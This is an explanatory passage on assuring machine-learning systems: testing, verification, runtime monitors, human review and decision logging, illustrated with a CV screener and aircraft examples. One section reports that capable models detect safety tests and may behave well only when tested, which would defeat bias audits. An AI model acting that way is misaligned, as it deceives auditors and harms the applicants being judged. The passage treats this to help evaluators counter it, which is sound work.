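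Testers can also make a good test unreliable by running it on many models and picking one that passes. Suppose a vendor trains 20 models, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and runs each on 3,000 test cases. Each model has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. If the models' failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does so. The vendor can then present that model's clean result, even though it was due to luck. Cima and colleagues warn that developers can invalidate their guarantees if they don't carefully control how they evaluate several models on the same test set. An assessor should ask how many models the vendor tested as well as how the chosen one performed.

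### Generalisation bounds

A model generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Learning theory offers guarantees of this, called generalisation bounds, which use the model's error on the training data to calculate an upper limit on its error on new data. If these bounds worked well, a vendor could support its claims without setting data aside for testing.

A simple version says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

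√[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of independent examples and M is the number of different models that the training procedure could have produced. M matters because a procedure that can choose among more models has more chances to find one that fits the training examples by luck.

M is 1 when a single finished model is tested on fresh data. With 10,000 test applications and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 6% would mean a true rate of at most 7.2%.

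The result is very different for the training data. Suppose the screener has a million weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are then 2 to the power of 32 million possible models, and ln M is about 22 million. With 400,000 training applications, the formula limits the true error rate to at most 530 percentage points above the measured one. This limit is correct but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To reduce it to 5 points, the vendor would need about 4.4 billion applications.

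The bound is so loose because it must hold for every model that training could have produced, including those that memorise the examples and fail on everything else. Training usually finds much better models, and mathematicians can tighten the bound by taking this into account, for instance by counting only models that a method chosen in advance can compress into a small file. If the screener fitted into 20,000 bits, the gap would fall to about 13 points. That would still be far too loose to show an error rate below 1%, so in practice a vendor that wants to show this has to rely on separate test data.

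### Proving a property of a network

Tests check one input at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has some property for every input in a set, even an infinite one. The user specifies a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verification tool then proves that the first guarantees the second, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Most tools work by following a whole range of inputs through the network. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2, and two neurons:

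- a = max(0, x + 1)
- b = max(0, x − 1)

The network's output is y = a − b, and the engineers need to prove that y never drops below 0.5. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. As x goes from 0 to 2, a lies between 1 and 3, and b lies between 0 and 1. The smallest possible y then seems to be 1 − 1 = 0, so the proof fails.

The network is actually safe, because a = 1 and b = 1 can't happen together. The first requires x = 0 and the second requires x = 2. A better tool keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. It has no trouble with a, which always equals x + 1 in this range. The other neuron is harder because it switches on at x = 1, so the tool replaces it with a straight line that is never too low. Here b is never more than x/2. The tool can now calculate that

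y ≥ (x + 1) − x/2 = 1 + x/2 ≥ 1

and the proof succeeds. In a large network, the tool repeats this layer by layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that uses geometric shapes called zonotopes. These pass through the multiplying and adding steps exactly, and the tool has to overestimate only where a neuron might switch on or off. If the overestimate satisfies the property, the real network must satisfy it too.

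Overestimates add up over many layers, so the proof may fail even though the property is true. The tool can then split the problem into cases. With x between 0 and 1, b is always 0, and even the simplest method shows that y is at least 1. With x between 1 and 2, a is at least 2 and b is at most 1, so y is again at least 1. But a network with 1,000 undecided neurons could need up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, so good tools do a lot of work to avoid splits.

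### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did as follows on some of the tasks:

| Network | Weights | Properties | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
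| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but some of its properties let only a single pixel change, and the tool had an average of 20 minutes for each property. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner couldn't settle 77 of their 200 properties in the 100 seconds allowed. Transformers, the design behind large language models, contain operations more complicated than a switch at zero, and these are harder to enclose in straight lines. Large language models also have billions of weights or more,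 so a vendor can't expect today's tools to verify a screener built on one.

Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties. But the task's designers had left out most images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could have scored 100%. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks.

On the main tasks, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. An assessor therefore can't accept a tool's proof without further checking. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check, which would let an auditor verify the result without trusting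 the tool.

Rounding can also invalidate a verification result. Many verification methods reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a property that holds in theory may fail on the aircraft's computer if the network is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues specified which software checks counterexamples so that everyone would get the same verdict, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could get different verdicts from other software.

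The disproved properties may be the most useful result for engineers. Each counterexample gives them an exact input to investigate, at which the network breaks its requirement and which random tests might never have hit. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Its properties required, among other things, that the prediction stay stable when sensor readings change slightly and that it fall within an expected range for certain inputs. The tool disproved 17 of the 62 properties.

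### Proving robustness is different from proving correctness

Most properties in the competition concern local robustness. Engineers take a picture, allow each pixel to change slightly, and use the tool to try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. A proof protects against small disturbances, including deliberate ones that a human wouldn't notice, but it doesn't show that the network recognises what is in a new picture.

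The vision transformers show that a robust answer can still be wrong. They label only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, yet the winning tool proved that many of their answers would stay the same if the pixels changed slightly. A network that answers "holding-position sign" to every input is perfectly robust. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works on robustness across the input space instead of around chosen examples, but extending the guarantee to more inputs does not make the answers correct.

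To prove that a network recognizes runway signs correctly, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that shows one. Nobody has such a description, and having one might make the network unnecessary. The collision-avoidance networks don't have this problem because each of their five inputs is a measurement with a known meaning, so engineers can write requirements as conditions on those numbers.

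In one of the competition's tasks, the designers tried to do something similar for images. They trained a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the scene, and connected it to the network that estimates distance. The verification tool can then check a meaningful statement, such as whether the estimate is close to 20 metres whenever the generator draws a vehicle 20 metres away. The winner proved 8 of 21 such properties and disproved 12. But the proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can draw, so they do not cover vehicles in snow if it never learned to draw them.

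Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to proofs of ordinary software in 1993. A proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world. Proofs of ordinary programs have since become much more practical, but the objection still applies. It is more serious for a camera system because so much of the system's task lies outside the description.

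The sentence classifiers show the limits of verification for text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers into one of two groups. Verification covers only the small network. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting numbers. The tool then checked whether every point in the box gets the same classification, and it found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of these may be points that no real sentence would produce, so the number of failures on real sentences could be lower. A proof covers a reworded sentence only if its numbers fall inside the box.

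The screener's vendor could still verify part of its system. If a small network calculates the final score from numbers such as years of experience and licences held, a tool might prove that an extra year of experience never lowers the score. It couldn't prove that the file converter and language model had extracted the right number of years from the CV.

### Records from actual use

A record of real operation removes some doubts about test conditions and tends to be much larger than any test. But a good record can end suddenly. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

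Driverless taxis have produced one of the largest operational records for a system with learned components. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, published a comparison of the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and adjusted the human crash rates to match Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

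Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, fewer with airbag deployments, and fewer with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, so an independent check of their analysis and the mileage would strengthen the evidence. The software changed during those years, so the record covers a series of versions rather than only the latest one. The record also reflects a complete service with detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, so a different company that used a similar neural network in another car couldn't claim the same record.

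Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. The American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Even if Waymo's 56.7 million miles had included no deaths, the 3/n rule would only have put the rate below 5.3 per 100 million miles. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1.2 would take 250 million miles without a death. The record can therefore show a large reduction in common crashes long before it can show whether fatal crashes have also declined.

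The employer will find it much harder to build a record for its screener, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, whereas a crash is visible. If the employer looks only at the people it hired, the screener may seem excellent even if it turns away hundreds of equally good candidates. The employer could send a few hundred randomly chosen rejected applications to recruiters each year, without showing them the scores, and interview those who look promising. This would take some time, but without it the employer has no way to estimate how often the screener rejects good candidates, which is the error it should worry about most.

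### Models that can tell when they are being tested

The most capable general-purpose models are harder to test because many of them now recognise, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark built to measure this ability.

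A model that recognises a test may give the answers that testers expect and behave differently with real users. Test conditions then no longer match use, and more testing can't fix this. If a model behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, 3,000 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 only for inputs that look like tests. Three million trials would lower that bound but still not measure failures on other inputs. In the foggy airport example, testers could at least add more foggy images, but here they may not know which details make a test recognisable.

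Suppose the screener relies on one of these models, and an auditor checks it for bias by sending in pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Two such CVs arriving together look very much like a test. The model might score them equally for that reason, but score similar applicants differently when their CVs arrive a week apart among thousands of others.

Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI notes that test environments need realistic data and realistic responses from the model's tools, because inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested. It also reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, instead of relying only on fixed tests. The employer could mix the auditor's CVs in with its normal applications over several weeks, using the same file formats, and compare their scores with those from the vendor's own tests.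 If the scores differ, the vendor's results are a poor guide to what applicants experience. If they agree, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised the auditor's CVs as tests too.

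## Limiting what the learned component is trusted to do

When testing can't show that a model is reliable enough, developers can design the system so that the model's errors cause harm only if something else also fails. This shifts part of the burden of proof from the model to the rest of the system.

| Arrangement | What engineers no longer have to show about the model | What they have to show instead |
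|---|---|---|
| A conventional monitor that can override its output | That every output is safe | That the monitor recognises unsafe outputs in time and the fallback works |
| A check on its inputs | That it copes with conditions outside its domain | That the check detects those conditions, and that the model performs well in all others |
| A second, dissimilar channel | That it meets the target failure rate alone | That the two channels rarely fail together |
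| Human review | That people can act on its output unchecked | That reviewers catch its errors in ordinary working conditions |

### A monitor that can override the model

*GURU* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, verified component supervises an unverified, high-performance one. A decision module switches control to a verified fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe range. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 uses the same idea. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) write in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that the standard offers another route to certification for functions too complex to be assured before use.

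Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A monitor can compare the aircraft's measured position with a map, without processing the images, and apply the brakes if the aircraft is more than 3 metres from the centreline. This takes only a small amount of ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way.

Choosing the 3-metre limit is harder. If the aircraft is moving at 10 metres a second and the network turns it 5 degrees off course, it drifts sideways at about 0.9 metres a second. If the taxiway ends 5 metres from the centreline, that leaves about 2.3 seconds after the aircraft crosses the limit to keep it on the taxiway. A 1-metre limit would double that time, but the aircraft would also brake for harmless wobbles. Torens and colleagues note that the standard gives only generic guidance on thresholds and leaves the choice to its users.

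False alarms can outnumber real ones. If the model errs once in 1,000 cases and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, the monitor raises about ten false alarms for every real one. This is tolerable if the fallback is harmless, but sudden braking may not be harmless if another aircraft is close behind.

### Checking that inputs lie inside the domain

Under EASA's guidance, as quoted by Torens and colleagues, systems should also be able to monitor whether their inputs lie within the model's operational design domain. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, built such a check for a network that detects people on an air taxi's landing pad. They set the domain at altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second, and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. They then made 12 drone flights, most over mannequins, and deliberately broke these limits on several. They labelled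 587 of the 6,993 images by hand to measure the network's performance.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 74% | 96% |
| Recall (share of mannequins found) | 51% | 87% |

The size of the improvement depends partly on how many bad flights the team chose to make. The 87% is more informative, because it means the network missed 13% of the mannequins even in the conditions it was meant for. An input check can't catch those misses, since the inputs were fine. A real landing would give the network more than one image, although successive images are similar.

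Altitude is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether an image is unusual. The team imitated a faulty lens by covering a lens with three layers of transparent tape, which blurred the images. Their brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of disorder) remained fairly similar to those of the other images. Only a measure of how many edges the images contained clearly separated the blurred ones, which scored at most 0.01, from the others, which scored at least 0.1. A monitor that checked only brightness would have missed the blurred images.

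Some designers use the model's own uncertainty estimates as a check. *GURU* warns that these estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check is needed most. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore uses them as one reason to stop relying on a learned controller when there is no longer enough evidence that it is competent, rather than as safety guarantees.

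An input check could have helped our rejected applicant. If the file converter finds no recent job in a two-page CV, the system could send the CV to a recruiter instead of scoring it. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't help applicants whose CVs the converter reads correctly and the model scores too low.

### A second, dissimilar channel

Engineers often protect a system against hardware faults by installing duplicates. A duplicate network doesn't protect against the network's own errors because, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. *GURU* describes a similar concern in the nuclear industry about common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. The main worry there is software faults shared by identical copies, and the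 established defence is to design the redundant channels differently from each other.

Channels with different designs can still share a weakness. The runway sign classifier used two different networks, but fog in front of its camera would affect both. A channel that used satellite positions and an airport map would be more independent, although it might share a power supply or an outdated list of signs. When two channels disagree, their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe response, such as stopping, or a third channel to break the tie.

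### How shared failures change the arithmetic

Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 cases, and a monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the error, the combined failure rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of the model's errors also defeat the monitor, perhaps because the same glare affects both. The rate becomes about

1/1,000 × 5/100 = 1/20,000

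This is 50 times worse. Making the monitor better at catching the other 95% of errors would barely help, because even if it caught them all, the rate would still be one in 20,000.

An assessor therefore needs to know how often the monitor misses this model's errors. By the 3/n rule, testers who want to show that it misses fewer than 5% need 60 model errors, all of them caught. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they need 3,000. Since the model errs once in 1,000 cases, they would have to run about 3 million cases to collect them, as many as they would need to test the combined system directly. They could find errors faster by searching for them, but those might differ from the errors that occur in use. So a monitor saves a lot of testing only if engineers have other reasons to trust it, such as a proof that it applies the brakes at 3 metres whatever the network does.

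Running the same network on several images raises the same problem. Pai analyses a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. It examines 12 images in a row and confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the system needs 6 detections out of 12. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000. If they all come from glare that lasts for the whole sequence, it overlooks one in ten. The target in Pai's example is about one failure in 5,000, so the system would easily meet it with independent misses but fall far short with lasting glare.

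### When a person is the safeguard

The target in that example is lenient because pilots are expected to see the signs and slow down anyway. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing warning as minor, and a minor failure is allowed to occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. If pilots come to rely on the warning, a missing one becomes more dangerous, even though the network has not changed.

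Psychologists call this kind of reliance automation bias. People overlook problems that an automated aid does not flag, and follow its advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both effects on 80 students doing a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that were always right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

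Professionals are vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
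| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If reviewers corrected 46% of a model's errors, an error rate of one in 1,000 would fall only to about one in 1,850, far from the one in a million that a good independent monitor might achieve. The 46% figure may not carry over exactly to other work, partly because 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and reviewers may be less watchful when errors are rarer.

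In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. An employer therefore can't assume that its recruiters will correct for bias in an AI screener.

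EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and its paper for aviation authorities suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For review to count as a safeguard, a reviewer needs the following:

- **Time.** Spending three minutes on each of the 80,000 rejected applications would take 4,000 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs. If the employer assigns one recruiter for an hour a day, most of the rejections will get no real review.
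- **Information.** The recruiter needs the original CV and the job's requirements. A score and a summary by the same model would repeat its mistakes. Recruiters should preferably record their own view before they see the score.
- **Authority.** The recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection without a manager's permission, and without having to write a justification that agreeing with the screener doesn't require.

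The employer can also measure whether the review works. Suppose several recruiters have agreed, without seeing any scores, that 100 applications deserve an interview. The employer can mix these in with the rejections and count how many the reviewers select for an interview. If they select 40, the review catches roughly 40% of such mistakes, and the employer shouldn't call it a reliable safeguard. Reviewers who don't have enough time to find errors may mainly be there to take the blame for them.

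### Checking what the model produces

Some learned systems produce output that others can check before anyone relies on it. For example, a language model might write the code for the landing gear warning. Engineers can then trace the code to its requirements, review it and measure its test coverage, as they would if a programmer had written it. The aircraft carries only the finished program, so nobody has to trace the model's weights to requirements.

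Aviation engineers qualify a tool by gathering evidence that they can rely on its output. According to EASA, tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this principle, spot checks don't exempt a tool from qualification, because they aren't full verification. Using the same model to write the code and its tests is also risky, because they may both reflect the same misreading of the requirement.

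In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem reported a much larger example. They used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to, because a small program called the Rocq kernel checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Users must still trust the kernel, the description of the computer that runs the program, and the statement of what the proof establishes.

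EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains what that statement covers. The proofs show that each of 239 small test programs that call the libraries finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a particular type of processor, a simplified model of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time. The proofs rule out a large and dangerous class of faults for far more inputs than testing could ever cover. But an image-decoding library could turn every picture upside down and still have such a proof, unless an assertion checked the picture's orientation.

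### A proof covers only the property stated

*VerusEval* (2026) points out that every program passes verification if the condition on its inputs (the precondition) can never be met or the condition on its outputs (the postcondition) is always true. In either case, the proof is valid but doesn't show that the program does what it should.

AI systems that write their own specifications make mistakes like these. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. Other specifications are too weak to exclude wrong answers. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. A model's specification checked only that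 the two numbers weren't both even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a high success rate can be. The researchers reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification, though this understates how many had a useful one, because a postcondition can also state a requirement directly.

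The team's own method required a reference to the specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two other sets of tasks. Ordinary tests therefore remain useful after a proof, because they can show that the specification doesn't describe what people wanted.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but their main point holds regardless. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification and making sure the model of the program matches the program itself. The proofs for the 123 libraries avoided part of this problem because they were about the compiled programs instead of a summary written by Claude. For the landing gear warning, a pilot and an engineer could read the short requirement and judge whether it is right, even if a machine wrote everything else.

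### Judgements with no independent check

The screener's overall verdict on an applicant is different because there is nothing to check it against. Recruiters disagree with each other, and rejected applicants never get to show how well they would have done the job. A second model trained on the same recruiters' decisions might agree with the first because it learned the same mistakes. Similar problems arise when a learned system grades an essay or predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, although the prediction about reoffending can sometimes be checked later.

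The vendor can still reduce how much depends on this judgement. It could use the model only to extract facts from each CV, such as a crane licence or five years of warehouse work, along with the passage each came from. A recruiter or the applicant could check those facts, and ordinary code could apply the job's written requirements. The employer would then have to decide openly whether five years are necessary. If more applicants qualify than the employer can interview, someone still has to choose among them, and a learned ranking at that stage would be as hard to check as before.

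## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

Even a well-tested screener with good safeguards will reject some people wrongly, and someone may later have to investigate one of those rejections. Suppose our applicant complains a year after her rejection. The vendor might be able to establish that her CV arrived at 10:42, the file converter dropped her last job, the model scored her 0.617 against a cutoff of 0.62, and no recruiter opened her file. It might also be able to reproduce the score by running the same model on the same text. Finding out why the model gave that text 0.617 rather than 0.7 is harder still.

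A good log is enough to establish what happened. To reproduce the score, the vendor also needs a working copy of the old model and control over how the computer runs it. An investigator who can rerun the model can begin to explain the score by putting the job that the converter dropped back into the text and checking whether the new score passes the cutoff. If it does, the converter's mistake kept the applicant below the cutoff, even if nobody can say how the model weighed the job. Some models also write out reasons for their answers, but these may not be the real reasons, so the log should store them only as part of the output.

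### What the AI Act and the draft standards require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The article specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance page, presents these fields as the minimum for all high-risk systems, but the Act has no such list for a screener.

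Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the employer. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for hiring, because Irish law normally gives people six months to bring a discrimination claim and allows an extension to twelve. An employer that deletes its logs as early as possible might do so just before a claim arrives. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years, so a court could have a description of how the screener worked but no record of whom it rejected.

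Two unfinished standards add detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard written for Article 12. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard builds on the international one and adds the link to the Act that creates a presumption of compliance. In June 2026 he reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. CEN's catalogue lists both for publication in mid-2027, about six months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

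The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), largely leaves the provider to choose which events to log, based on risk. These may include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, drift in the model's behaviour, and human interventions. The provider must justify its criteria for choosing events and the accuracy of its timestamps, and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, only logs that serve legal or regulatory purposes need long-term storage.

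The European draft standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, counts the absence of an expected action as an event, so a log could record that no recruiter opened a file. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost job is hard to restore, so the vendor may need to keep its logs for much longer than six months.

However, the draft sets a modest target for traceability. A regulator or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The screener's logs could do this without letting anyone reproduce our applicant's score.

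### A record of one rejection

To reconstruct a particular decision, an investigator needs roughly the following:

| Field | What the screener should store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The CV file as it arrived | Nobody can tell a bad CV from a bad conversion |
| Preprocessing | The converter's version and the text it passed on | The missing job stays hidden |
| Model and prompt version | A hash of the weights, and the exact written instructions | The vendor examines the wrong model |
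| Settings | Cutoff, randomness settings, number format, type of processor | A rerun gives a different score |
| Retrieved documents | The job description and hiring guidelines as they read that day | The employer has edited them since |
| Tool calls | Each request to another service, and the reply | "No licence found" may have meant that the register was offline |
| Output | The score, any text, and the resulting decision | The vendor has nothing to compare a rerun with |
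| Human action | Who opened the file, what they saw, how long they spent and what they did | A click on "confirm" looks like a careful review |
| Time | A timestamp for each step | Nobody knows whether the recruiter decided before seeing the score |

The entry for human involvement is easy to neglect. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, or from oversight that nobody carries out. The vendor should also be able to trace the model version to its training data. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, suggests giving each training run a unique identifier.

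Developers often leave the information an auditor would want most out of their logs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to software libraries for responsible AI, only 118 concerned fairness, and developers did not log measures such as differences between groups. Commercial hiring systems may be better or worse than these projects. An employer can calculate selection rates for men and women later only if it can link its decisions to records of applicants' sex.

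### Storage, privacy and old models

If each record takes up 20 kilobytes, 100,000 records a year take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storage can be a serious problem for systems that process video, but for text the hard part is to justify keeping so much personal information and to protect it.

The employer can limit the risk by storing names separately from decisions and encrypting each CV with its own key. When the retention period ends, the employer deletes the key, which makes the CV unreadable and leaves the rest of the log intact. It also needs a way to suspend deletion when someone complains, so that the record still exists if a court orders its disclosure.

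Keeping old models usable is harder than keeping their files. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only 14 gigabytes. But to run it in five years, the vendor will need the same software libraries and preferably the same kind of processor. If the vendor rents a model from another company, that company may withdraw it, leaving the log as the only evidence. The vendor can test its archive by rerunning, say, 50 old decisions every few months.

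### What a hash-chained log proves

An investigator also has to know that nobody has altered the log. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the one before:

hashₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Suppose the employer learns that an applicant is suing, and an employee changes entry 5,000 from "CV not opened" to "CV opened". The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. The employee can update the stored hash, but that changes the hash of entry 5,001 too, so he has to update every later entry as well.

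A computer can rewrite the chain for a whole year's log in seconds, so the chain is useful only if someone outside the employee's control holds a recent hash. The employer could send the latest hash to a timestamping service every night, which would reveal nothing about the applicants. If the employee rewrites the chain, its hashes will no longer match those held by the service.

Checking the log's hash chain against the deposited hash shows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries it covers, but not that those entries were true when they were recorded. If the software records "reviewed by recruiter" whenever someone clicks through a list, the chain will preserve that misleading entry. The check also can't detect events that were never logged. Giving each applicant a numbered receipt helps, because she can then point out that application 61,204 is missing from the log.

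As with the training data, the chain must stay intact when a CV is erased, so its entries should contain only hashes of the CVs. The employer should add a long random value to each CV before hashing it, and destroy that value along with the CV. Otherwise, someone with another copy of the CV could hash it and check whether the person it describes had applied.

### Why the same CV can get different scores

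Even with a perfect log, a rerun may not reproduce the logged score. One reason is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Some models don't let users change this setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not offer it.

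Outputs can vary at temperature 0 too, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding 4 again also gives 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

If an applicant needed 1,005 points, she would pass or fail depending on the order of addition. Real computers keep more digits, but models perform billions of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

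The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its processors divide up long sums differently depending on how many requests the batch contains. With few requests, two parts of a chip might calculate (a + b) and (c + d) separately, while with many, one part might add all four numbers in sequence. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same batch gives exactly the same result every time, so the processor isn't behaving randomly. But our applicant's score may depend on how many other people were using the server, which neither she nor the employer can see.

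The company hosting the model may also change the model or how it runs without telling anyone. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues, which found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A host can also run the same weights in a different number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats and found that they produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. Many of these differences were harmless, but on one set of school maths problems, 19% of a model's final answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. An auditor whose copy runs in another format may therefore fail to reproduce an unaltered log.

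A vendor can detect many such changes by sending the same few test CVs every day. It should also ask for a fixed, dated version of the model, although the number format may still change.

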